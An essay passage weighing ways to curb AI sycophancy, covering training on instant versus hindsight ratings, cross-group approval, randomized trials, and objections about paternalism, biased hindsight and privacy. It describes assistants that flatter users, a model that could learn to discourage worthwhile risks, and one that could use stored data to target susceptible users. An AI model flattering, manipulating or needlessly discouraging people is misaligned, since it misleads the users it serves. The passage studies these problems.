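Developers are known to train deployed assistants on instant ratings, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Cross-group approval has had a small role. In 2024, Anthropic added a disability rights principle from its public experiment to the rules for Claude 3. Hindsight training apparently exists only in papers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken part in randomized trials for research, but neither appears to have said that a trial stopped a launch.

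The objection of paternalism is strongest when users know what they are choosing. Most people in Ibrahim's experiment preferred the sycophantic version after trying the others, and the woman with the food truck may know the odds and want encouragement. Using hindsight ratings partly addresses the objection, because they reflect the user's own later opinion instead of the developer's. A developer can also offer warmth without approval. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly, human-like style did not significantly change how an answer affected people's judgement of a conflict. For the same reason, toning down the style while still endorsing the user would do little good.

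Ratings given in hindsight are also biased, because people don't see the results of options they turned down. In the shopping study, only people who bought something learned whether it met their needs. Similarly, a user who keeps her job will never find out whether the food truck would have succeeded. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to discourage risks in general, including ones worth taking.

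Privacy limits every remedy that depends on what happens after a conversation. The developer has to store the user's plan, contact them later and perhaps ask about money, health or a marriage. Protecting susceptible users also requires identifying them, and a model trained on ratings could use the same information to target them. Asking permission would make the follow-up less intrusive, but users who agree may differ from those who refuse, including in how easily an assistant can influence them.
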